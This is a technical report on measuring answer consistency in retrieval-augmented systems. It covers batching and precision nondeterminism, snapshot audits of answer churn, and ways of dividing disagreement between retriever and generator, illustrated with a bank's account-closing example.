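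Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They ran each text twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The most probable token never changed between the two runs alone. In the batch, it changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where its score had been less than 0.05 above the next token's. "Call" led "Visit" by 0.04 in the earlier example, so a busy server could reverse an answer like that one.

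Small rates add up over a long answer. On school arithmetic problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a small model's answers differed in at least one token when the problem was run in a batch of 32 instead of alone. The effect also depends on text length. In one test, batches of 8 and 16 made a difference at 384 tokens, but batching made none at 512. A bank that tests prompts of only one length could wrongly conclude that its system always repeats its answers.

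Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, all with greedy decoding. For a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning, the output differed between combinations on over 90% of a set of mathematics problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. In one case, "know" was more likely than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less likely in another (46.64% to 46.65%). Accuracy varied much less than the text did, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points across the 12 combinations for Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems in BF16.

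The remedies reduce speed or increase memory use. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues' alternative stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. This saves about a third of the memory, and it kept differences below 3.4%. Another option is software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such software produces identical output across repeated runs, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it runs at about half the speed.

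A method that needs less computation recalculates only the final layer in FP32, and only when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, used it to reduce differences between the outputs of two 16-bit formats. On one type of processor, it raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the delay. The benefit vanished at batch sizes of 8 or more, so the method would do little for a service that processes many requests at once.

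Some of the disagreement in the Con-RAG scores may therefore come from numerical variation, even with greedy decoding. The paper doesn't report repeated runs of an identical prompt, so the amount is unknown. It is probably small for short answers, which have few tokens that could change.

### Vectara's index

Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented systems, has its own measure based on repeated runs. Its *Is Your RAG Consistent?* shows five answers to a question about AI in manufacturing, all generated from the same documents at temperature 0. Three are identical and two differ slightly in wording, but all five reach the same conclusion. At temperature 0.7, no two answers are identical, though the conclusion is still the same.

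To calculate the index, the software scores each answer, for instance on how well the documents support it, and takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

Consistency-Adjusted Index = μ / (1 + σ)

Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the index is 0.52. Three scores of 0.3 give an index of 0.30.

The index mainly measures quality. For scores between 0 and 1, σ can't exceed 0.5, so even the most erratic system's index is only a third below its mean score. The index can also miss contradictions. If one answer gives the phone procedure and another the branch procedure, and the documents fully support both, both answers score 1 and the index is also 1. Vectara also applies the index to similarity scores between pairs of answers, which should reveal such a difference.

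Vectara tested its own system on 100 questions, reusing the same passages for every run of a question. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-3.5 on most measures at temperature 0. Raising GPT-4o's temperature to 0.7 slightly lowered the index for factual accuracy and for similarity between answers. These are a vendor's results on its own documents, and both models are now old.

### Separating the effect of a change from repeat disagreement

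Repeated runs matter most when a bank wants to know what a change to its system has done. If it adds pages to its collection and asks the same question once before and once after, the new pages may be responsible for any difference between the answers, or the system might have given two different answers anyway.

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, present a method for telling these apart, the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. A snapshot is the system with one particular version of its collection. The audit collects two independent answers to each question from the old snapshot, L_a and L_b, and two from the new one, H_a and H_b. The function k is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. For question i, the agreement within snapshots is

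w_i = ½ [k(L_a, L_b) + k(H_a, H_b)]

and the agreement across snapshots is

c_i = ¼ [k(L_a, H_a) + k(L_a, H_b) + k(L_b, H_a) + k(L_b, H_b)]

The result is the average of w_i − c_i over all questions, which Ning and Li call excess answer churn. It equals the disagreement across snapshots minus the repeat disagreement. Here are three possible outcomes for the savings-account question:

| Old collection | New collection | w | c | w − c |
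|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone, phone | branch, branch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| phone, phone | phone, branch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| phone, branch | phone, branch | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The negative value arose by chance because each snapshot has only two answers. If the new pages have no effect, positive and negative chance values cancel out on average over many questions. The audit keeps the negative values because dropping them would make the average too high.

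Comparing single answers has no such correction. Suppose the system always answers either "phone" or "branch", and it answers "phone" 60% of the time with the old collection and 40% of the time with the new one. One old and one new answer will differ 52% of the time. But two answers from the same collection already differ 48% of the time, so changing the collection adds only 4 points. A bank that compared single answers might attribute the full 52% to the new pages.

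The new pages moved 20% of the answers from "phone" to "branch", but excess churn is only 4 points because it is half the sum of the squared changes in probability. A moderate shift on many questions therefore produces a small figure. Excess churn is more useful for detecting whether a change had an effect than for estimating how many customers will notice it.

### What happened when the collection grew

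Ning and Li tested the audit on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using a search index split into seven shards. The system could search one shard in the old snapshot and all seven in the new one. For each question, it retrieved the top eight documents and sent the identical prompt and documents to the generator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, twice. Any disagreement between the two answers therefore comes only from the generator and the service that runs it.

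An LLM judge decided whether two answers gave the same fact. It saw the question, but not the documents, the reference answer or the snapshot that produced each answer. A separate comparison checked whether the texts were identical after standard clean-up. Ning and Li registered the plan for both question sets in advance. The results are in percent, with the excess in percentage points:

| Comparison | Disagreement across snapshots | Repeat disagreement | Excess | 95% interval |
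|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Natural Questions, meaning | 21.125 | 10.875 | 10.25 | 7.2 to 13.4 |
| 400 Natural Questions, text | 81.2 | 74.75 | 6.4 | 4.2 to 8.8 |
| 200 TriviaQA questions, meaning | 5.4 | 3.25 | 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.5 |
| 200 TriviaQA questions, text | 38.5 | 35.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 to 6.3 |

On Natural Questions, comparing single answers by meaning would have made the effect look twice as large as the excess. Comparing them by text would have made it look almost 13 times as large, because three-quarters of repeated answers differed in wording even when nothing had changed. The effect on TriviaQA was much smaller, and the interval for meaning only just excludes zero.

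Exact match fell by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and rose by 1.25 on TriviaQA. The 400 questions from Natural Questions gave 800 pairs of old and new answers. In 46 pairs only the old answer matched the reference, and in 34 only the new one did, so most of these changes cancelled out. In another 155 pairs, the answers had different meanings but neither matched the reference, so these changes didn't affect accuracy. These counts include disagreement that also occurs between repeated runs, so some of the changes would have occurred without the extra shards.

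The answers changed much less than the documents did. On Natural Questions, the two snapshots shared an average of only 1.19 of their eight documents per question, and none of the questions had the same eight documents in both. Yet 79% of the answer pairs agreed in meaning.

Forty of the 400 Natural Questions account for 10 of the 10.25 points of excess. On each of these, the two old answers agreed with each other, the two new answers agreed with each other, and both old answers disagreed with both new ones. For example, the system named Darth Vader's ship as the Devastator both times with one shard and as the Executor both times with seven. Some changes were improvements. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, the system answered "unknown" both times with one shard and correctly named Polly Walker both times with seven.

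Some of these 40 reversals may be due to chance. A question whose answer is equally likely to go either way in both snapshots has a one-in-eight chance of appearing as a reversal. If such questions caused all the repeat disagreement, they would produce about 11 of the 40 reversals. Collecting more than two answers per snapshot would help identify the real reversals. Chance doesn't inflate the excess in the same way, because the excess also includes the chance results that lower it.

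Ning and Li repeated the test on 100 of the Natural Questions with a second generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The excess in meaning was 8.75 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 14.25, and exact match rose from 38% to 41%. On the same questions, V4-Flash had an excess of 9.25 points and no change in exact match. This is limited evidence that the effect is general, because both models come from the same company and the connection to the service also changed.

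No person checked the judge's decisions, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, agreed with 95.7% of them on a sample of 50 questions. The excess was 11.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts and 9.5 with the original judge's.

The experiment also added the shards in only one order, so different pages might have changed more or fewer answers. On Natural Questions, exact match was slightly higher without documents (17.6%) than with seven shards (15.1%), which suggests the system was not well tuned. Ning and Li left temperature and top-p at the provider's defaults and did not record the values. The 10.875% figure is therefore specific to that service, and a bank would have to measure repeat disagreement on its own system before judging the effect of new documents, a new release or a different wording.

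## Dividing the blame between retriever and generator

A bank whose customers get different answers to reworded questions has to decide whether to work on the retriever or the generator. The propagation gap is the disagreement that disappears when every paraphrase comes with the same documents. A team can blame the retriever for this gap and the generator for the remaining disagreement only if wording and documents affect the answer separately, and they often may not.

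### How the gap changes with document overlap

The Con-RAG paper reports the gap for Natural Questions according to how much the retrieved documents overlapped. For each question, the researchers calculated the average overlap between the paraphrases' documents and then sorted the questions into three groups. These are the LLM judge's scores for Llama-3.1-8B without consistency training, in percent, with the gap in percentage points:

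| Document overlap | Share of questions | End to end | Fixed documents | Propagation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 31 | 41.5 | 67.0 | 25.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 45 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 4.3 |

With five documents per search, an overlap of 0.2 means that two paraphrases share one or two documents, and 0.5 means three or four.

End-to-end consistency rises by 23 points from the first group to the last, while generator consistency, measured with the documents fixed, is nearly the same in all three. This counts against the idea that questions with low overlap are simply harder to answer consistently, because generator consistency should then be lower for them too. These results are much better evidence that different documents lead to different answers than the comparison between question sets, where TriviaQA combined low overlap with the most consistent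 answers.

The first group has 31% of the questions but accounts for about half of the overall gap (0.31 × 25.5 = 7.9 of about 15.4 points). The last group accounts for only one point. A bank with a similar pattern could focus on the questions with the lowest overlap.

The groups may still differ in other ways, because the researchers did not choose the overlap of each question. For example, the collection might have more conflicting passages on questions with low overlap, so swapping one passage for another does more damage. The groups are also small. If the set has only about 100 questions, the 4.3-point gap comes from about 24 questions, and the true gap could easily be zero.

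Ning and Li found a weaker relationship when they kept the wording fixed and enlarged the collection. On the 40 Natural Questions where the answer reversed, the old and new searches had an average of 0.83 of eight documents in common, compared with 1.23 on the others. But answers did not change steadily more often as overlap fell, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Ning and Li had few questions with high overlap to compare with the rest. The average overlap across all questions was 1.19 of eight documents, a Jaccard similarity of only 0.08.

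### The gap as a share of all disagreement

Dividing the gap by all end-to-end disagreement gives the share that disappears when the documents are fixed. On TriviaQA, for example, 22.2% of Llama's answer pairs disagree end to end and the gap is 10.7 points, so the share is 48%. The shares in this table are arithmetic on the published scores and do not appear in the Con-RAG paper:

| Question set | Disagreement, Llama (%) | Gap, Llama (points) | Share, Llama | Share, Llama, by BLEU | Share, Qwen |
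|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 22.2 | 10.7 | 48% | 30% | 54% |
| HotpotQA | 37.5 | 9.4 | 25% | 19% | 38% |
| 2Wiki | 34.5 | 10.9 | 32% | 16% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 51.8 | 21.5 | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| ELI5 | 37.2 | 11.4 | 31% | 7% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | 46.8 | 15.0 | 32% | 10% | – |

A bank choosing where to spend money should look first at how many percentage points of agreement a repair adds, because a repair may help few customers even where the share is large. On TriviaQA, where Llama's share is largest, fixing the documents brings only half as many answer pairs into agreement as on MuSiQue.

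The retriever's share also depends on how the test compares answers. On ELI5 it is 31% with the judge but 7% with BLEU, because BLEU counts differences in phrasing, and most of these remain when the documents are the same. With so few questions per set, a difference like that between 25% and 32% could be due to chance.

In the first row, the generator's 52% is what remains after subtracting the retriever's 48% from 100%, so the two figures don't establish how much of the disagreement each component causes.

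### When the answer changes only if both change

Suppose the first customer's search returns a chunk about closing an account by phone. The second customer's search returns the same chunk and also one with the heading "How to shut down an account at a branch". The second customer wrote "shut down", so the generator follows the branch chunk. With the first customer's wording, it would follow the phone chunk even if both chunks were in the prompt. Combining each wording with each set of documents gives four answers:

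| | Original question's documents | Paraphrase's documents |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I close my savings account?" | phone | phone |
| "What steps should I take to shut down my savings account?" | phone | branch |

The two customers' actual answers are in the top left and bottom right cells, and there are two ways to get from one to the other. If we change the wording first and keep the original documents, the answer stays "phone". It becomes "branch" only when we then change the documents, so the retriever gets all the blame. The fixed-document condition follows this route.

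If we change the documents first and keep the original wording, the answer again stays "phone". It becomes "branch" when we then change the wording. The generator now gets all the blame, even though the system is the same and only the order of the two changes is different.

Averaging the two orders gives each component half of the blame, a rule that game theorists call the Shapley value. That split doesn't describe what happened here, because the effect occurred only with both changes.

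To write this down, let Y(w, d) be 1 if wording w with documents d gives a different answer from the original question with its own documents, and 0 otherwise. If q₀ is the original wording, p the paraphrase, and D₀ and D_p their documents, the interaction between wording and documents is

I = Y(p, D_p) − Y(p, D₀) − Y(q₀, D_p)

An interaction of zero means that the two separate effects add up to the whole. The example above has an interaction of 1. Other combinations are possible:

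| Case | New wording only | New documents only | Both | Retriever's part, wording changed first | Retriever's part, documents changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only documents matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both changes needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either change enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The changes cancel | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the third case, the gap is zero, so the retriever appears to have no effect, although the documents it retrieved would have changed the answer even if the wording had stayed the same. In the last case, the gap is negative, so it cannot be expressed as a share of the blame.

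*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes the same problem in medicine. A treatment cures a patient, but only in combination with aspirin, which he takes only if he is treated. If he received the treatment while his aspirin stayed at its untreated level, which is zero, he wouldn't recover, so the treatment has no "natural direct effect". If he went untreated but took the aspirin he would have taken with the treatment, he wouldn't recover either, so it has no "natural indirect effect".

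The question's wording corresponds to the treatment, and the documents correspond to the aspirin. The fixed-document condition measures the direct effect, and pairing the original wording with the paraphrase's documents would measure the indirect effect. In the savings-account example both effects are zero, even though the two customers got different answers. The propagation gap measures a third effect, that of changing the documents once the new wording is in place.

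### How often effects fail to add up

No study on wording and consistency reports all four cells, so nobody knows how common such interactions are. Evidence from another measure suggests that gains from separate parts of a retrieval-augmented system often don't add up. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested this by comparing expected and actual gains. Based on their individual gains, three retrieval techniques together should have raised a ranking score by 46.6%, but a system that combined them gained 17.2%. Across 17 such combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%.

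This is probably because the techniques overlap. For example, a reranker, which sorts the retrieved passages a second time, already does some of the filtering that another technique would do. Levy and colleagues also found that a stronger generator helped a simple system far more than an elaborate one. But the combined gain in faithfulness (agreement between answers and documents) was close to the sum of the separate gains. Their experiments measure quality, not agreement between paraphrases, so they show that a bank should check for interactions but not how large those interactions are likely to be.

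When the score is a percentage of pairs, the effects of two independent causes don't add up exactly, because both can affect the same pair. With fixed documents, 30.3% of Llama's answer pairs on MuSiQue disagree, and letting each paraphrase retrieve its own documents adds 21.5 points. Suppose that different documents break agreement independently of the wording and never restore it. To add 21.5 points, they must affect about 31% of all pairs, because only the 69.7% that agreed with fixed documents can add to the disagreement, and 0.697 × 0.31 is about 0.215. Wording and documents would then do about equal damage, although the added 21.5 points are only 42% of the total disagreement.

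### The missing test

The Con-RAG experiments cover three of the four cells. They include the original question with its own documents, the paraphrases with the original's documents, and the paraphrases with their own. The missing test gives the generator the original wording with each paraphrase's documents. If uᵢ = LLM(q₀, R(pᵢ)) is the answer from the i-th paraphrase's documents, averaging over pairs as before gives

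C_doc = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} sim(uᵢ, uⱼ)

With five paraphrases, this takes five more generated answers per question and no more searches, because the team has already retrieved the documents.

The test gives a second figure for the retriever. Changing the documents first assigns it 1 − C_doc, and changing them last assigns it the gap, C_gen − C_e2e. On TriviaQA, the gap is 10.7 points. If C_doc were 0.89, the first figure would be 11 points, and it would hardly matter which one the team used. If C_doc were 0.97, the documents alone would cause only 3 points of disagreement. The retriever's share would then be 14% or 48% depending on the order, and the team should report both.

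Averages can hide interactions. If both changes are needed for some questions and either is enough for others, the two figures can agree even though the effects are not additive for any question. The team also needs to compare the four cells question by question.

Each figure also corresponds to a different repair. Pearl describes a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headache needs to know whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin, and the natural direct effect measures this. In the bank's case, software could convert every customer's question to a standard wording for the search but leave the customer's own words in the generator's prompt, as the fixed-document condition simulates. Or it could search with the customer's words and give the generator the standard wording, as the missing test would simulate.

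*Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) uses a related design to test whether one retriever's measured advantage over another depends on how the prompt asks for an answer. It takes the documents from two retrievers, BM25 and the dense BGE, and changes only the wording of the generator's prompt. It varies the instructions, not the customer's question, but a bank could use the same procedure to test paraphrased questions.

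### What the gap does predict

Arguably, a bank needs to know what would happen if it made every wording retrieve the same documents, not how to divide the blame. The gap measures this effect whether or not there are interactions. In the savings-account example, the gap is 1, which correctly predicts that the disagreement would disappear. If the second customer's question also retrieved the original documents, both customers would get the answer "phone".

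This reply justifies reporting the gap, but its prediction holds only for the documents used in the test. Suppose the bank makes retrieval consistent by giving both customers the paraphrase's documents instead. The answer is still "branch" in the bottom right cell and "phone" in the top right cell, so the customers still get different answers even though they now have the same documents.

In experiments by Hagström and colleagues, shared passages helped only if they were relevant, which suggests that the choice of documents matters in practice. A bank that plans to change its embedding model should therefore run the fixed-document test with documents from the new retriever. It should also check accuracy, because the gap doesn't predict it.

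If answers disagree almost as often when the documents are held fixed as when they aren't, standardizing on those documents won't help much, and the bank can rule out that repair before paying for it.

### Adding repeated runs as a third step

The Con-RAG framework does not separately account for disagreement among answers when the same wording is repeated. If a bank applied the framework to an assistant that samples its answers, it would attribute some of this random disagreement to changes in wording.

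*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive language models are to changes in the prompt, has the same difficulty. It splits the variation in scores into a part due to differences between test items and a part due to changes to the prompt. When models sample their answers, random variation is counted in the prompt part, so the paper treats that part as an upper bound on the effect of prompt changes.

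A third step can separate the two. It is this report's own extension of the Con-RAG framework, and it uses the repeat disagreement that Ning and Li subtract in their audit. Let C_rep be the average agreement between two runs with the identical question and documents. Then

1 − C_e2e = (1 − C_rep) + (C_rep − C_gen) + (C_gen − C_e2e)

Suppose a bank measures the following:

| What differs between the two runs | Agreement | Added disagreement | Label |
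|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 10 points | Sampling |
| Wording | 0.80 | 10 points | Wording |
| Wording and documents | 0.60 | 20 points | Retrieval |

The total is 40 points. Without the first row, the bank would attribute 20 of them to the generator's sensitivity to wording and might start an expensive retraining project, although 10 of those 20 appear even when the wording stays the same.

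To make the rows comparable, the bank should run each of the second row's paraphrases twice with the same fixed documents, instead of repeating only the original question. With five paraphrases, that gives ten answers per question. Five more answers with the paraphrases' own documents and five for the missing test bring the total to 20 per question, or 4,000 for 200 questions. Most banks can afford to generate that many, though the judge also has to compare them.

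The three parts always add up to the total because C_rep and C_gen cancel out of the formula, so the sum is not evidence that the causes are separate. The split depends on the order of the steps, as it does in the two-way version. For instance, the original documents might all describe the phone procedure, so that repeated runs always agree, while a paraphrase's documents describe both procedures and the generator picks one at random. The resulting disagreement would appear in the table as "retrieval", although it also requires sampling. Repeating each paraphrase with its own documents would reveal the role of sampling.

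The 10 points attributed to sampling also don't predict how greedy decoding would change agreement. When two wordings slightly favor different answers, as with "Call" and "Visit" earlier, the split attributes nearly all of the disagreement to sampling, but greedy decoding would give the two customers different answers every time. A bank that switches to greedy decoding has to measure agreement again afterward.

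If the search itself is unstable, the last row also includes disagreement that has nothing to do with wording.

### Correlating each component with the whole system

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) used a different method to find the responsible component. They altered the questions, measured how much each component's accuracy changed, and calculated how closely those changes tracked changes in the whole system's performance.

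They used five kinds of disturbance. GPT-4o produced three of them by adding redundant information to the questions, making them more formal or making them ambiguous. A program produced the other two by introducing typing errors into 10% or 25% of the words. For example, "when does the cannes film festival take place" became "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" in the formal version and "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" in the ambiguous one. They made five versions of each question for every kind of disturbance.

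Perçin and colleagues built 12 systems by pairing each of four retrievers (BGE, Contriever and two versions of BM25) with each of three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each system, the retriever passed its top five documents to the generator, which used greedy decoding. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with almost 15 million documents.

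They also tested the generators without a retriever, in two ways. In the closed-book test, the generator receives no documents and has to answer from its training. In the oracle test, it receives only documents known to be correct. An answer counts as correct in all these tests if it contains the reference answer.

The retrievers lost a lot of recall when the questions were changed. On Natural Questions, BGE's recall in the top five documents was 64.6% for the original questions, 61.7% for the formal ones, 51.6% for the ambiguous ones and 34.4% for those with typing errors in a quarter of the words. Perçin and colleagues report that keyword search withstands typing errors better than dense search. This is true in percentage points, since the basic version of BM25 lost 19 and BGE lost 30, but not in relative terms. BM25 started at only 35.9%, so it lost 52% of its recall, while BGE lost 47%.

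Typing errors also hurt performance badly in the closed-book test, but much less when the generator had the correct documents. In both tests, redundant information had little effect on results for the two general question sets and a large effect on results for BioASQ. A generator's sensitivity without documents therefore does not reliably predict its sensitivity in a retrieval-augmented system.

On Natural Questions, the accuracy of the complete systems rose and fell with the retriever's recall. On BioASQ, the dense retrievers' recall fell only a little with redundant or ambiguous questions, yet the systems' accuracy fell considerably. The correlations for BGE with Llama-3.1-8B show the same contrast:

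| Question set and component | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, retriever | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Natural Questions, closed book | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Natural Questions, oracle | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| BioASQ, retriever | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BioASQ, closed book | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
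| BioASQ, oracle | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

For Natural Questions, the retriever has the highest correlation in every column for all 12 systems. For BioASQ, the retriever has the highest correlation only for typing errors, while the oracle test has the highest for the other three disturbances.

But the BioASQ pattern depends partly on the retriever. With Contriever or either version of BM25, results for formal wording correlated most with the retriever's results for all three generators. Results for redundant and ambiguous questions sometimes correlated most with the retriever's and sometimes with the oracle test's. Testing only BGE would have led to too general a conclusion about biomedical questions.

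### Why these correlations can't apportion blame

The correlations are weak. The highest in the table is 0.40, and its square, 16%, is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. This doesn't mean that the retriever is responsible for 16% of the failures.

Suppose rewording makes the retriever lose the necessary passage for 40 of 100 questions. The generator still answers 30 of them correctly because it learned those answers in training. The other 10 answers become wrong, and no other answer changes. The retriever's failure caused all 10 errors, yet the correlation between losing the passage and losing the correct answer is only 0.41, because most of the retriever's failures didn't change the answer.

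A correlation can also appear without one component affecting the other. The ambiguous versions came from prompting GPT-4o to make the question "unclear to answer", for instance by replacing "rapper" with "artist". Such a change can make the search less precise and also make it harder for the generator to identify which person the question is about. Retrieval and answers would then both get worse, even if better documents wouldn't have improved the answers. Some of the ambiguous questions no longer have the same answer as the original, so a different answer isn't always an error.

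With 378 BioASQ questions, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.1 in either direction. Small differences between the correlations therefore mean little, and BGE's 0.05 and 0.04 are compatible with no relationship.

The tests also leave out combinations of wording and documents that are necessary for a causal comparison. The oracle test fixes the documents, but it uses ideal ones instead of those the original question retrieved. A generator that copes well with a clean passage might still react to wording when the prompt also includes four distracting passages. Perçin and colleagues don't combine the original wording with the documents retrieved for the disturbed question, either. And since they measure changes in correctness, they count a switch from one wrong answer to another as no change.

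The study is still useful for choosing what to test. Which component matters most can depend on whether a question contains typing errors or redundant information, and on whether it is general or biomedical. A bank should therefore calculate its propagation gap separately for short queries, misspelled ones and long explanations, because a single average could hide opposite problems.

### Asking without any documents

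The closed-book test can help show where a particular wrong answer came from. Suppose a bank's assistant says closing an account costs $25, although the current fee is $30. The bank then asks the same question without documents. If the generator again answers $25, it probably learned the old fee in training. If it answers "I don't know", the $25 more likely came from one of the retrieved passages.

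If the generator outputs $25 without documents and a retrieved passage also gives $25, the error could come from the generator's training or from the passage. The bank can remove that passage and ask again. If the answer changes to $30, the passage was necessary for the error, although training may have contributed too.

Ning and Li compared answers with and without documents for the 40 Natural Questions whose answers reversed when the collection grew. On 29 of them, the generator gave the same answer twice without documents. That answer matched only the one from the smaller collection in 11 cases, only the one from the larger collection in 10, and neither in 8. So the reversals were not mainly caused by new documents overriding what the generator had learned, or by the generator falling back on its training. Ning and Li caution that an answer without documents doesn't directly measure what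 the generator has learned, because the prompt is different. To find out which passage changed an answer, a bank has to add and remove passages one at a time while keeping the wording fixed.

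## Systems in which the model decides when and what to search

The tests so far assume that the system searches exactly once, with the customer's own words. Many newer systems let the language model control the search. In adaptive retrieval, the model, or a rule based on its token probabilities, decides whether to search at all. In agentic retrieval, the model also writes the search query, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

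If q is the question, s₁ the first search query and D₁ the documents it returns, the process is

s₁ = LLM(q), D₁ = R(s₁)

s₂ = LLM(q, s₁, D₁), D₂ = R(s₂)

and so on, until the model answers with y = LLM(q, s₁, D₁, s₂, D₂, …).

The retriever receives queries written by the generator, not the user's question q. If "close" and "shut down" lead to different documents, the generator wrote different queries. But giving every paraphrase the same documents still removes the disagreement, so the propagation gap would attribute it to the retriever. A bank might then buy a new embedding model, which could help only if the two queries mean the same thing.

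If the model searches when answering one customer but not the other, the overlap score is 0. If it searches for neither, the formula gives 0/0, so the team also has to decide whether to count that as agreement.

### One question, two sets of searches

Jang and colleagues, whose results on spelling errors appeared earlier, publish one case search by search. The question is which of two films has the director who was born earlier, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. A person reworded it to begin "Who was born first director of". QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote these queries:

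| Search | Original wording | Reworded | Similarity of queries | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | director of the adventures of priscilla, queen of the desert | the same, without the comma | 0.99 | both |
| 2 | director of harvest 3000 years | the same | 1.00 | both |
| 3 | "harvest: 3,000 years" director birth year | harvest 3000 years movie director | 0.85 | original only |
| 4 | giuliano carnimeo birth year | harvest 3000 years korean movie director | 0.13 | original only |

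The first two searches probably returned the same documents for both wordings, because BM25, the retriever in most of these experiments, ignores commas. So the model had read much the same text in both cases when it wrote a different query for the third search, and the retriever returned different documents only after that.

Rerunning the reworded question with the documents retrieved for the original might make the two answers agree, which would suggest that the retriever caused the difference. But the cause could be the question's wording or, because the experiments used a temperature of 0.7, random sampling. Running each wording several times would help distinguish these causes.

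The original run also made a mistake. *Harvest: 3,000 Years* is an Ethiopian film by Haile Gerima, not by the Italian director Giuliano Carnimeo. The fourth search still counted as successful because a search only has to retrieve one document marked as evidence for the question.

### How often rewording changes the search

Jang and colleagues took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2Wiki, MuSiQue and SQuAD, whose questions are each about a single Wikipedia passage. They automatically generated six versions of each question: one more casual, one harder to read, one phrased as a statement, one phrased as a command, one misspelled and one ungrammatical.

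Twelve volunteers from language-technology research or related fields also wrote two rewordings for each of 100 questions per set, 1,200 in total. They saw the answer, and their instructions allowed them to add or leave out information as long as the answer still fitted, so some of these rewordings may not be strict paraphrases.

The study compares two ways of controlling the search. DRAGIN calculates the model's uncertainty from its token probabilities and attention weights, and starts a search when the uncertainty passes a threshold. In Search-o1, the model writes search queries while reasoning, up to 15 on multi-hop questions and up to 5 on the others.

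With QwQ-32B, human rewording changed whether the model searched on up to 55% of questions. This figure appears to count a question if either of its two rewordings changed the decision, so a single rewording would have changed it between 27.5% and 55% of the time. On SQuAD, the rate was 44.6% with greedy decoding and between 42.7% and 45.5% at higher temperatures, so sampling can't be the main cause.

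A changed decision about whether to search does no harm if the model can answer correctly with or without searching. Jang and colleagues call a decision overconfident when the model skips a search it needs to answer correctly. With spelling errors, such cases reached 9.4%.

The loss of accuracy under spelling errors reported earlier came from QwQ-32B with Search-o1 on 2Wiki. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 49.0%, with standard deviations below 2 points, so the drop was not due to variation between runs. Questions reworded as statements, as commands or to be harder to read all scored between 63% and 64%. The human rewordings scored 57.5%, but they cover only 100 of the 500 questions, so part of that difference may come from the selection of questions.

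To compare the number of searches, the study calculates

|searches for the rewording − searches for the original| / max(1, searches for the original)

If the original question took two searches and the reworded one took four, the change is 100%. The table gives the average change over the six machine-made versions of the 2Wiki questions. The spread is the average of 1 minus the cosine between the vectors of two answers, so identical answers would score 0. Accuracy is measured on the original wording.

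| Control of the search | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Change in searches | Spread of answers | Accuracy, QwQ-32B | Change in searches | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search every time | 39.1% | – | 0.432 | 28.6% | – | 0.547 |
| DRAGIN | 41.0% | 81% | 0.414 | 31.8% | 50% | 0.511 |
| Search-o1 | 20.6% | 46% | 0.667 | 62.2% | 81% | 0.465 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that better performance does not bring greater robustness. QwQ-32B with Search-o1 is by far the most accurate combination, but its number of searches varies as much as any in the table. Its answers also vary more than those of Llama-3.1-8B with DRAGIN, which is 21 points less accurate. Within each model, though, the more accurate methods gave more similar answers, as expected when questions have a single correct answer.

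Some of the 81% comes from random sampling rather than wording. At a temperature of 0.7, the number of searches can change even when the question doesn't, and the study reports variation between identical runs for accuracy but not for the number of searches. Some of the study's other figures look wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B with Search-o1 on Natural Questions, the answers to four of the six versions have a similarity of exactly 1.000 to the original answers, yet their accuracy differs by up to 8 points.

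Extra searches can be a sign that the model isn't finding what it needs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares different agents on the same 830 questions. Where the agents disagreed, those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than those that answered incorrectly, and their recall was 54 percentage points higher. An unusually long search could therefore be a warning that the answer may be wrong.

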